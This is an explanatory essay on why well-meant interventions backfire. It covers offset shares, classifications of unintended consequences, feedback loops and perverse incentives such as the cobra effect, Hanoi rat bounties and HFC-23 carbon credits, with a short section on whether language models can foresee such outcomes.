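# Why well-meant interventions backfire, and whether language models can learn to see it coming

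## What counts as a perverse outcome

An intervention is a deliberate change to rules, prices, services or information, made to improve a stated outcome. A perverse outcome, or backfire, occurs when the intervention leaves that outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. Social scientists have studied such reversals at least since the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay on unanticipated consequences. They attribute them to a fairly small set of recurring causes, such as badly designed rewards or the false sense of security that comes with protection. The same causes can also reduce a benefit without reversing it. A newer question is whether language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recognize these causes in an unfamiliar case and predict their effects.

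In an invented example, households in a town in a dry region used 1,000 units of water a day last August, and the council wants to reduce that. It limits lawn sprinklers to Mondays and Thursdays and expects to save 100 units a day. Lawns turn brown, as the council's engineers had predicted. Everyone waters at once on the two permitted evenings, and water pressure drops on the upper floors of blocks of flats, which nobody had foreseen. Many residents, afraid of missing their turn, also leave their sprinklers running hours longer than before.

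The council expected the brown lawns but did not want them, so they are an unintended effect but not an unanticipated one. The drop in pressure is both unintended and unanticipated. Both are side effects, meaning unintended changes in something other than the council's target, household water use. The longer watering affects household water use itself. If it uses up 30 of the 100 units, the offset is partial, and the town still saves water, though less than planned. If residents water so much on Mondays and Thursdays that the town uses more water than it would have without the rule, the outcome is perverse.

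Whether an outcome is perverse depends on the intervention's goal, not its overall harm. Suppose a rule meant to save water lowers the water pressure, leaving firefighters without water, and a house burns down. The rule may have done more harm than good, but as long as it saved water, it did not backfire.

### Unintended but foreseen

Much writing on policy treats "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. The social scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that this is a mistake, one that Merton's own later work encouraged, and that it hides a class of decisions. Unanticipated effects are always unintended, but people often foresee an effect they do not intend and go ahead anyway. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug does not want its side effects, but knows about them and weighs them against the cure.

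One of de Zwart's political examples is China's one-child policy. Official statistics for 2010 show 118 boys born for every 100 girls, and scholars often call the imbalance an unintended consequence of the policy. De Zwart agreed that it was unintended, but not that it was unforeseen. Drawing on the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, he pointed out that officials had expected the imbalance, since they barred scholars from studying it and had rural cadres teach that girls were the equals of boys. He called results that are foreseen but unintended "permitted outcomes". He also thought that treating them as unforeseen suits both analysts, who look perceptive for uncovering them, and politicians, who escape blame. De Zwart chose his examples to make a point, so they show that harm is sometimes foreseen, but not how often, and he conceded that researchers would have to check case by case.

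Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, accepted the distinction but argued that de Zwart had drawn it too coarsely. Unintended effects can be welcome. A government that withdraws banknotes to fight tax evasion may also push people towards digital payment without having planned to. More important for forecasting, a government can foresee the kind of effect but misjudge its size. A rise in polluting emissions of 0.5 per cent and a rise of 75 per cent are the same kind of effect, but only the larger is likely to make a policy fail. The sprinkler council might have known that residents would water for longer but estimated the extra at 10 units when it was really 120, and so failed to foresee the backfire.

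Better forecasts do little to prevent side effects that decision-makers have already accepted. A warning about the water pressure would have helped the council, but another warning about the lawns would not, because it had already accepted brown lawns in order to save water. Backfire is different, because a council that wants to save water has no reason to accept a rule it expects to waste water. If it adopts the rule despite that forecast, it is either betting that the forecast is wrong or pursuing another goal, perhaps to be seen acting before an election.

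### The counterfactual and the offset share

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Comparing this August's water use with last August's can therefore mislead. Suppose this August is hot, and the town uses 1,030 units a day when it would have used 1,100 without the sprinkler rule. Anyone who compares that with last year's 1,000 will conclude that the rule backfired, when it saved 70 units a day. Now suppose instead that this August is cool and wet, and the town uses 920 units a day when it would have used 900 without the rule. The council announces a saving of 80 units a day, although the rule has raised consumption by 20.

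Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, most reliably by assigning the intervention at random. Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster describe such a trial in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017). The nonprofit Seva Mandir held regular mobile immunization camps in rural India. At a randomly chosen subset of the camps, it gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when the child had completed the schedule. Full immunization reached 39 per cent in the communities around these camps and 6 per cent in the control communities. The control communities stand in for the counterfactual, so the combined effect of the gifts and the reliable camps is 33 percentage points. Estimates are less reliable without random assignment, which matters most when the apparent backfire is small. If the sprinkler town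 would have used 925 units in its cool August without the intervention, rather than 900, the backfire of 20 units becomes a saving of 5.

The offset share is the part of the planned benefit that people's responses cancel:

offset share = 1 − (actual benefit ÷ planned benefit)

With a planned saving of 100 units a day, the sprinkler rule could turn out as follows.

| August | Use without the rule | Use with the rule | Actual saving | Offset share | Result |
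|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 1,100 | 1,030 | 70 | 0.3 | Partial offset |
| Same as last year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | Benefit entirely lost |
| Cool | 900 | 920 | −20 | 1.2 | Perverse outcome |

An offset share above 1 therefore means the intervention backfired. The share can also fall below 0. If the rule saved 130 units, the share would be −0.3, a case Singh and Kotasthane call an underestimation of planned benefits.

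The measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the planned benefit. If the council had promised to save 200 units and still saved 70, the offset share would be 0.65 instead of 0.3, even though residents behaved the same way. The threshold of 1 would not change, because the share exceeds 1 only when the actual benefit is negative. Second, the measure attributes the whole shortfall to people's responses. If the engineers had overestimated the number of sprinklers in town, part of the "offset" would come from their mistake. The planned benefit therefore has to be a sound estimate of what the intervention would achieve if people complied with it and otherwise behaved as before.

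### What a mechanism is

A mechanism is the chain of responses by which an intervention produces its effect, described generally enough to apply in other settings. For example, the residents of one town ran their sprinklers until midnight on a Thursday. That fact is specific to the town, but the mechanism behind it is that people who may use something only at set times use more of it at those times, which might equally apply to drinkers in a bar that has to close early.

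Philosophers use the word "mechanism" in several ways, which Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018) compare in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*. The three use it to mean a stable arrangement of parts that together produce behaviour none of the parts shows alone. In a toilet cistern, for example, pressing the lever causes a flush, provided that the cistern is full and nothing interferes. Medical researchers and many social scientists mean the sequence of steps between cause and effect, which is close to the sense used here. The social theorist Jon Elster is more sceptical. For him, mechanisms are familiar causal patterns that start under conditions we mostly do not know, or have consequences we cannot determine: "They allow us to explain, but not to predict." One reason is that they often come in opposing pairs. The memory of a good experience can make the present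 seem better, or duller by comparison. Similarly, a sprinkler rule might make residents take what water they can, or it might remind them of the drought and make them careful.

Elster's objection is stronger against people who reason from a mechanism alone than against those who also check the local facts, as a decision in Rwanda illustrates. In 2013 the country's president asked J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for lessons from evaluations across Africa. The one that stood out was of a Kenyan programme that showed eighth-grade pupils a ten-minute video and statistics on the higher rates of HIV among older men. In a randomized trial, the number of girls who became pregnant by an older man within a year fell by more than 60 per cent.

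This programme had succeeded, so neither a list of past failures nor a record of its own results could have raised the worry that it might backfire in Rwanda. J-PAL asked why it had worked. Girls had probably not known that older men were the riskier partners, and avoided them once they learned it. For the programme to work the same way in Rwanda, girls there would have to be unaware of this too, but a two-week survey found that most of them already knew it. Many overestimated the overall level of risk. Of the students surveyed, 42 per cent thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the actual rate among men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 per cent (in the Kenyan district it was 28 per cent). Accurate statistics might therefore have taught Rwandan girls that unprotected sex with men of any age was much safer than they had feared, and they might have had more of it. J-PAL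 advised against the campaign. No trial has tested this forecast, and according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, the programme might have worked in Rwanda after all.

A forecaster who considers mechanisms can also draw on more evidence. Only one rigorous trial, the Indian one, had tested gifts for completing a course of vaccination. But more than half a dozen trials, covering six preventive health products in five countries, had shown that small price cuts sharply raise demand. Those trials are relevant because a gift to parents works partly like a price cut, by offsetting the cost of the trip to the clinic.

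### Language models in brief

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. In fine-tuning, developers change the weights further by training the model on a chosen set of examples, such as policy cases with known results. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A prompt is the input a user gives the model, such as a question with some instructions, and it does not change the weights. Researchers compare models using benchmarks,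 which are fixed sets of questions with a grading rubric. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers were already in the model's training material, which makes the benchmark much less useful because the model can score well from memory.

### Naming, predicting and knowing the limits

To foresee a backfire, a person or a model has to name the mechanism, predict the direction and size of its effect, and identify cases where the mechanism will not operate. These are separate abilities, and a good score on one is weak evidence of the others.

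Teachers can usually test whether people understand a concept by asking them to define it. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy can usually spot an instance of it, because human misunderstandings follow a limited number of patterns and a good definition rules most of them out. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that definitions were not a reliable test for the models of the time. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Yet on concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. They misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared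 with half the time for guessing. One model, GPT-4o, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Developers have since replaced all seven models and the concepts did not come from policy, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would handle the sprinkler rule, but they are a good reason not to test it by asking for definitions.

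Predicting the direction and size of an effect requires quantities as well as concepts. The prediction "People will water for longer on the permitted days" is correct for both the town that saves 70 units and the town that wastes 20. To distinguish the two towns, a forecaster needs a rough estimate of how much watering the rule prevents on the other five days and how much residents add on Mondays and Thursdays. Elster's opposing pairs also make this harder, because the forecaster must judge which of two plausible responses will be stronger.

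To predict when a mechanism will not operate, one has to know the conditions it needs. Residents whose sprinklers shut off automatically after twenty minutes cannot water until midnight, and residents who pay a steep price for every extra unit of water may not want to. Cartwright and colleagues argue that people routinely make such judgements without fully understanding the mechanism. They learn markers, which are observable signs that a system is of the right kind, and cautions about what would disrupt it. J-PAL used such a marker when it considered where else gifts might raise vaccination. In the Indian study area, 78 per cent of children got at least one vaccine even without gifts, which suggested that parents could reach a clinic and did not object to vaccines, and that the problem was getting them to return. Sierra Leone, Karachi and the Indian state of Haryana had the same drop-off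 after the first dose. Where most children had never had a single dose, gifts such as lentils would probably do little.

An adviser who can't tell a rule that will backfire from one that only resembles a famous failure will predict backfire for both. How often that prediction is right depends on how common backfire is in general. False alarms also do harm. If a council believes one, it will drop a sprinkler rule that would have saved water.

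## How social scientists have classified unintended consequences

Social scientists have drawn up many lists that an adviser could use to check a new rule for trouble. Jon Elster, in a chapter titled *Unintended Consequences*, doubts that there can be a "general theory of unintended consequences" and starts a catalogue instead. The catalogues mostly don't conflict, because they cover different things. Robert Merton classified the reasons people fail to foresee an effect, and the French sociologist Raymond Boudon studied how sensible individual choices add up to a result nobody wanted. Students of crime and policing have classified the ways a remedy makes a problem worse, and public health researchers have classified the harms.

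### Reasons for failing to foresee

Merton's 1936 essay gave five reasons why actions have unintended consequences. People may not know enough (ignorance), or they may know the facts but reason badly from them (error), for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they never consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may act because their basic values demand it, regardless of the consequences. And a public prediction can defeat itself when people hear it and change course. *Unintended Consequences*, the journalist Rob Norton's encyclopedia entry for Econlib, gives the example of warnings of mass starvation, which helped to spur the farm research that has since made such a famine unlikely.

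The list is useful for prevention because the reasons on it call for different remedies. J-PAL's two-week survey in Rwanda addressed ignorance, but it would have done little to sway a minister who had already promised the campaign and did not want to hear about its risks.

Applying the list is harder, because a coder has to know what the planners were thinking. Even readers of the essay divide the list differently. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, says there are five sources but names six, listing complexity separately from ignorance. Norton takes the immediacy of interest to mean that someone deliberately ignores the side effects. His example is a nation that bans abortion on moral grounds although the resulting children may be unwanted, a consequence he calls unintended but not unforeseen. That makes it an odd example for a list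 of reasons why people fail to foresee consequences. The moral grounds would also fit Merton's "basic values" at least as well.

Norton also writes on Econlib that the law of unintended consequences is at work "always and everywhere". Merton's five reasons explain why surprises happen, not how often, so they do not support that claim. The economist Albert Hirschman later listed the claim that reform backfires as one of the stock arguments against reform.

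### Sensible choices with an unwanted total

Boudon looked at the people who respond to a change, who need not be ignorant or mistaken. *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* (Favre, 1980) gives Boudon's definition of a perverse effect as an unintended and unforeseen effect that arises when many individual actions combine. This definition is wider than backfire, because it includes traffic jams and bank runs even if nobody was trying to improve anything.

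Boudon's best-known model concerns promotion. *The Logic of Relative Frustration* (Berger and Diekmann, 2015) works through it for six people, who can be thought of as employees deciding separately whether to compete for a better post. Those who stay out end up with 6.5 points, competitors who win with 10, and competitors who lose with 5, because their effort was wasted.

With one post on offer, entering pays only if few others enter. Three competitors can expect 6.67 points each on average, slightly more than they would get by staying out, but four can expect only 6.25. Rational employees therefore enter with whatever probability makes the two choices equally good, which here is 55.1 per cent. Since 16.7 per cent of the group wins, 38.4 per cent on average competes and loses. Then the firm creates a second post. Now entering pays even if all six do it:

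(2/6 × 10) + (4/6 × 5) = 6.67

So all six employees enter, and four of them (66.7 per cent) lose. The firm has doubled the chances of promotion, but the expected number of disappointed employees has risen from about 2.3 to 4. If the firm had created the post to make its staff more content, and contentment depended on how many people lost, the policy would have backfired.

The result depends on the number of posts and how tempting the prize is. A third post would reduce the losers to half the group, because everyone is already competing and no one else can join. If the prize were less tempting, the share of losers might not change. Berger and Diekmann stress that the model contains no general law linking opportunity to frustration.

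People also behaved differently from the employees in the model. In Berger and Diekmann's three laboratory experiments, the share of losers stayed constant or rose only slightly as the number of posts grew, although frustration did rise on a measure that included everyone's comparisons with others. In *Does Improved Upward Social Mobility Foster Frustration and Conflict?*, Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024) ran a much larger online experiment with 2,114 people in the United States, in groups of 6 or 20. For groups of 6, the model predicted that the share of losers would be 36.5 per cent with one post, 66.7 per cent with two and 16.7 per cent with five. Instead, the share fell steadily, because more people competed than predicted when there was one post and fewer did when there were more.

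The same experiment supported a different part of Boudon's account. Losers were more frustrated and more willing to pay to destroy some of another player's earnings. But winners also became more hostile, and total hostility did not rise as posts became more plentiful. Boudon's model shows that a reversal can occur without anyone being foolish, but it has failed its largest test as a forecast of what people will do.

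### How a remedy feeds the problem

In *Fatal Remedies*, first published in 1981, the sociologist Sam Sieber (2013) named seven "conversion mechanisms" that turn an intervention against its purpose. The intervention may disrupt something else people depend on (functional disruption) or give opportunists something to exploit (exploitation). Staff may come to treat the procedure as the goal (goal displacement). The people it targets may be angry (provocation) or start to live up to the label officials have given them (classification). Planners may promise more than they can deliver (overcommitment) or reassure everyone so well that nobody attends to the problem any more (placation).

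Gary Marx proposed narrower categories for policing in *Ironies of Social Control* (1981), drawing on published cases and on seven years of interviews and observation in 18 American police departments. He distinguished three situations by what the authorities do and intend. Only escalation, in which they enforce a rule and encourage rule-breaking without meaning to, is an unintended consequence of trying to stop crime. In nonenforcement, they knowingly let offences pass, often in exchange for a service such as information. In covert facilitation, they deliberately use deception to encourage an offence.

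One of his cases is an order in Boston to enforce traffic laws more strictly, which led to more high-speed chases and more injuries. A driver who might have faced a minor charge could end up facing one for manslaughter. Marx listed five elements of escalation:

- more frequent violations
- more serious violations
- new kinds of offender or victim, in addition to the old ones
- more committed or more skilful offenders
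- offences that exist only because of enforcement, such as resisting arrest

If the police wanted fewer violations, only the first element is backfire in the strict sense. Marx's cases show that escalation happens, but he did not think it was the usual result. He thought offenders probably more often changed their place, method or target, without much change in the total.

The criminologist Peter Grabosky listed bad outcomes separately from their causes in *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention*. The outcomes include escalation, displacement, creative adaptation by offenders, perverse incentives and "over-deterrence", in which a measure also discourages lawful activity. The causes are bad science, bad planning and poor implementation.

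His account of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study shows why he needed both. This programme near Boston offered young people at risk of delinquency tutoring, health care, counselling and support for their families. Participants and administrators praised it. But when Joan McCord compared participants with a control group decades later, the participants were more likely to have offended, and they also did worse on mortality, stress-related disease and alcoholism. Grabosky filed the case under escalation, although nobody had enforced anything, so he used the word more loosely than Marx did. The label also doesn't explain why things got worse. McCord suggested that staff had brought values that conflicted with those of the families, or that the help had raised expectations which turned to resentment when it stopped. A planner would choose different staff if the first explanation were right,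 and end the help gradually if the second were.

Grabosky also predicted that physical and situational measures, such as locks and barriers, would be most prone to displacement, adaptation and over-deterrence, and that social programmes would be most prone to escalation. He called these hypotheses tentative, and he based them on his reading of cases rather than on a count.

### Kinds of harm and the path to them

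Public health researchers have mostly classified unintended consequences by the type of harm. One framework has five categories. Direct harms include injuries from a campaign to promote sport, and psychological harms include the distress of a false alarm after screening. An equity harm occurs when a programme helps the well-off more than the poor, even if nobody is worse off in absolute terms. Group and social harms include stigma, and the bad influence that teenagers can have on one another when a programme brings them together. Opportunity harms are the loss of benefits that the same money could have bought elsewhere.

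Christakis (2009), in *Indirectly doing harm*, sorted harms by who bears them. One man takes drugs for tuberculosis and dies of the liver damage they cause. Another dies of a drug-resistant strain, which exists largely because other people misused antibiotics. Medicine harmed both men, but only the first stood to benefit from the treatment that caused the harm. Christakis argued that weighing benefits against harms within one person differs from weighing them across people. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an overarching framework*, have since tried to combine such classifications into one framework for anticipating and assessing unintended effects in public health.

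British evaluators proposed "dark logic models" to explain how a programme could cause harm, which a list of harms does not do. A logic model is a diagram of the steps by which a programme should lead to its benefits. In a dark logic model, planners draw the steps by which it could lead to harm. They do this before the programme starts so that they know what to measure.

The proposal grew out of the unexpectedly bad results of a programme in England for 13- to 15-year-olds, which aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school through mentoring, sport, arts and extra education. Evaluators compared 27 sites with 27 similar places without the programme. Girls in the programme had nearly four times as many pregnancies, and truancy was more than twice as common. The evaluators had not assigned the programme at random and they lost touch with many participants, so they concluded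 only that it was ineffective at best and probably harmful. They later suggested explanations for the results but had not collected the data to test them.

The path they reconstructed begins with recruitment targets. Youth workers under pressure to fill places took pupils whom schools had sent on day release. Those pupils missed ordinary lessons, felt that adults had labelled them troublemakers, and spent their time with others who took risks. To find such a path in advance, the evaluators recommended thinking about how staff and participants would respond to the rules, asking local people, and comparing the programme with similar ones that had worked or done harm. An American programme that had worked, for instance, had not selected young people for their risky behaviour.

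The reconstruction is plausible, but it was made after the outcome was known, which makes the path much easier to trace. Few evaluators were trying to trace such paths at the time. Of 43 study plans that Britain's main funder of public health evaluations had supported between 2010 and early 2014, 14 did not mention harm, and only one included a plan to examine how harm might arise.

### Feedback loops and delay

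A dark logic model usually runs in one direction, from programme to harm, but in many backfires the harm also changes what the authorities do next. System dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, represents such cases as loops of cause and effect.

In a reinforcing loop, a change in one quantity leads to a further change in that quantity in the same direction. Savings earn interest, which increases the savings, which then earn more interest. In a balancing loop, the change leads to a push in the opposite direction, as when a fall in room temperature switches on a heater, which warms the room. To tell the two apart, modellers mark each link with a plus if the quantities it connects move the same way and a minus if they move opposite ways. A loop with an odd number of minuses is balancing; otherwise it is reinforcing.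 A delay is a link that takes time to act.

System archetypes are combinations of feedback loops that recur in many settings. Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) made them popular among managers. In the archetype "fixes that fail", a balancing loop acts quickly and a reinforcing loop acts later. The sprinkler rule is an example if the town would have used a steady 1,000 units a day all summer without any restriction.

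| Week | Watering days allowed | Daily use | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | 900 | 100 |
| 5 | Two | 960 | 40 |
| 6 | One | 920 | 80 |
| 10 | One | 1,030 | −30 |

In the first week, the rule works as the engineers planned. Over the next month lawns go brown, and residents who are afraid of missing their turn start watering for longer. The council sees water use rising and allows watering only one day a week. Water use drops again, which seems to confirm that strictness works. But people are even more afraid of missing their only turn of the week, and by week 10 they leave their sprinklers on all night.

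In the balancing loop, high use leads to a stricter rule (plus), which lowers use (minus). In the reinforcing loop, where every link is a plus, higher use leads to a stricter rule, then more fear, then longer watering and, after a delay, higher use. An evaluator who measured only in weeks 1 and 6 would report two successes.

Such delays also occur outside invented towns. Grabosky cites work by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues, who found that brief arrests for domestic violence deterred offenders at first but later increased offending in some groups. Marx compared escalation to "deviation amplifying feedback", a reinforcing loop, and cited an account in which punishment leads to worse offences, which lead to harsher punishment. He also warned that offending can rise after an arrest without such a loop. For example, someone on parole can go back to prison for acts that are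 legal for everyone else.

If the council recognizes the "fixes that fail" pattern, it has a reason to measure again in week 10. The diagram alone is not enough to predict backfire, because its arrows do not show how strong each loop is.

### One rule under four schemes

The loops are one description of the sprinkler rule. The other schemes pick out different facts about it.

| Scheme | Code for the sprinkler rule | What the coder must know |
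|---|---|---|
| Merton | Error, if engineers assumed people would water for as long as before; immediacy of interest, if the council wanted a quick saving and never considered their response | What the council knew and thought |
| Boudon | Perverse effect: each household sensibly waters when it may, and together they cause low pressure that nobody wants | What each household gains or loses by its choice |
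| Grabosky | Displacement to the permitted evenings, or creative adaptation; caused by bad science | How residents responded, and what the planners misunderstood |
| Five kinds of public health harm | Equity harm, because upper-floor flats lose pressure and gain nothing; psychological harm, if residents worry about missing their turn | Who is worse off, and in what way |

All four codes can be right at once. None of them alone would tell the council whether the rule has backfired.

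### Which labels two readers would share

The simplest distinctions are the most dependable. The evaluation of the English youth programme separated backfire ("paradoxical effects") from harmful side effects ("harmful externalities"). Two readers who agree on the target and the counterfactual should rarely disagree about which of these occurred. The same is true of Christakis's distinction between harm to the people treated and harm to others. It is also true of most of Marx's five elements of escalation, since a coder can count chases or charges of resisting arrest.

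Two readers given the same loop diagram will classify the loop identically, because they only have to count the minus signs. But they may draw different diagrams of the same case if one includes residents' fear and the other leaves it out. Boudon's scheme has a similar weakness, because outside a laboratory the coder has to guess the payoffs, though anyone can check the arithmetic for six employees whose payoffs are known. Among the public health categories, a campaign that makes overweight people ashamed could count as a psychological harm or a social one, and an opportunity harm depends on what the money would otherwise have bought.

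Merton's reasons and the lists of ways remedies fail are the least dependable classifications. Marx and Grabosky both describe how strict drug enforcement drives out amateur dealers and leaves the trade to organized professionals, but Marx classifies this as escalation and Grabosky, citing Marx, as creative adaptation. Grabosky also uses "moral hazard" both for people who stage a crime to collect a reward and for people who take risks because they feel safe. In his list, "displacement" means the movement of crime, while Sieber's "goal displacement" means officials losing sight of their purpose.

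Grabosky says that his types are not mutually exclusive, so two readers can give the same case different labels without either being wrong. The readers would do better to agree on who changed their behaviour, what those people gained by it, and how the change affected the targeted outcome.

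## Perverse incentives and the cobra effect

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that gives people a reason to worsen the outcome it was meant to improve, or to fake an improvement. It arises under three conditions. First, the reward or penalty depends on a measure, such as the number of dead rats people hand in, rather than on the outcome, such as how many rats remain. Second, people can change the measure without improving the outcome. Third, doing so is less burdensome for them than the honest way, counting any risk of punishment. In the cobra effect, people produce the thing they are paid to remove.

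### The arithmetic of a bounty

Suppose a town has 1,000 wild snakes and offers 10 coins for each dead one. Catching the first snake costs 4 coins in time and trouble. The cost rises by 1 coin for every 100 snakes removed, because the remaining ones are harder to find. Anyone can breed snakes for 6 coins each. For simplicity, assume wild snakes do not reproduce.

At first, catching snakes is cheaper than breeding them, so the third condition does not hold and the bounty works. After 200 catches, the next wild snake costs 6 coins to catch, so people switch to breeding and the wild population stays at 800. If nobody could breed snakes, people would keep catching them until a catch cost 10 coins, which would leave 400 in the wild, as the council had expected.

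Each bred snake earns its owner 4 coins, so breeders raise more of them until the council finds out and cancels the bounty. The caged snakes are then worthless, and their owners let them go.

| Stage | Wild snakes | Reduction | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's plan, with no breeding | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Bounty running, claims from bred snakes | 800 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Bounty cancelled, 100 snakes released | 900 | 100 | 0.83 |
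| Bounty cancelled, 500 snakes released | 1,300 | −300 | 1.5 |

The scheme backfires only if the cages hold more than 200 snakes when it ends. If they hold fewer, the town wastes money but still has fewer snakes than it started with, so a perverse incentive doesn't always make the original problem worse.

The council would have done better to offer a lower bounty. At just under 6 coins, breeding snakes is unprofitable, and catchers still remove almost 200 snakes. Raising the bounty to 10 coins does little except encourage people to breed snakes.

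The proof the council accepts also matters. If the council pays for rats but asks only for their tails, a catcher can cut off the tail and let the rat go. The rat then breeds, so rats stay plentiful and easy to catch.

### Delhi's cobras and Hanoi's rats

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial Delhi. In the story, British officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the anecdote in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra later retold it on the podcast Freakonomics but was vague about who had devised the plan. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) found little evidence that the events happened.

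*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, draws on newspapers and government records. In 1872, the southern province of Madras began paying two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for each venomous snake. People claimed rewards for 74 snakes that March and for 425,057 a year later. In May 1873, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper article that September said "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the money, but the writer doubted that they needed to, since the province had so much scrubland full of snakes.

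The rumour then influenced policy. In 1877, the government of Bombay argued against raising its rewards because that would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of it. Ten years later it asked local naturalists, who called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". They thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office in London, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes grew too slowly for breeding to be profitable. He supported the rewards, so he had a motive to play down the problem, but if he was right, the third condition did not hold.

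The Friends of Snakes Society, which campaigns to protect snakes, found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution anywhere in British India. But its records come mainly from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so they cannot rule out a cobra farm in Delhi.

The evidence from Hanoi is better. In 1902, French officials feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread plague, so they paid one cent for each rat's tail. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (Franceschini, 2020), an interview, the historian Michael Vann described finding about a hundred daily forms in a French archive, which listed the number of rats killed between April and July. The count rose from a few hundred a day to more than 20,000 on 12 June, then dropped to nothing. The forms did not include an explanation, which Vann spent two decades piecing together from other records. Officials had discovered that people were farming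 rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed, while smugglers brought in more from the surrounding region.

The daily counts do not show when people switched to farmed rats. The May and June figures that Vann gives on Freakonomics cover hired exterminators, before officials opened the bounty to everyone, though Franceschini dates the bounty to April. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann says that the French were paying for a scheme that was "actually increasing the number of rats". That is plausible, but the forms count only dead rats, and ships and trains were bringing in rats anyway. Hanoi is therefore good evidence that the bounty created a perverse incentive, but weaker evidence that it increased the number of rats.

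In 2007, Fort Benning, an American army base in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. One local business owner said that a piglet cost $5 or $10, so buying tails from farms would have been very profitable. Robert Holtfreter, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, tracked the living pigs and estimated that there were about 1,000 at the start. Hunters reported killing more than that in a year and a half, yet he found that the population had roughly doubled.

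This apparent cobra effect probably had other causes. The end of a drought helped the pigs, and so did the free cafeteria waste that the base gave hunters to use as bait, which fed the many pigs they failed to shoot. There were some signs of cheating. A meat processor told Freakonomics that people had asked him for tails, and some hunters reported improbable numbers of kills at a single spot. But few people thought that cheating was widespread, and a tail from a farm inflates the count of dead pigs without increasing the number of live ones.

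### Carbon credits for a waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let projects in developing countries sell credits for cutting emissions. Each credit allowed a buyer in a rich country to emit one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that about a third of all credits went to factories that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

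The rules based the reward on the harm the gas did rather than the cost of destroying it. Scientists had estimated that a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne earned 11,700 credits. According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, those credits sold for around $140,000, about 70 times the cost of incineration. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a 2006 newspaper report on a factory in the Chinese city of Quzhou, where a $5 million incinerator was expected to bring in about $500 million in credits.

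Factories can control how much waste they make. Well-run American plants produced between 1.5 and 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and badly run plants produced more than 4. At the prices above, a manager who let the rate rise from 1.5 to 3 would gain about $207,000 per 100 tonnes of refrigerant, after paying to burn the extra gas.

The regulators anticipated some of this. From the third version of their rules, they capped each plant's credits using its highest refrigerant output in the early 2000s and its lowest waste rate, up to a maximum rate of 3 per cent. They also excluded new plants, so the credits did not lead companies to build factories, contrary to common belief. But they had announced the programme in 2003 and used production data up to 2004, so managers had time to raise the output that would set their caps. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that they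 did.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Their refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. The campaign group EIA (2010) described two plants that raised their waste rates once they could earn credits, and several that made exactly as much refrigerant each year as the rules would credit.

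The pattern was even clearer in Russia, under a related scheme with different rules. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied plants that earned credits for abating HFC-23 and SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), waste gas at two plants rose steeply after crediting began in 2008, with no matching rise in the output of their main products. Growing demand for those products therefore cannot explain the extra waste.

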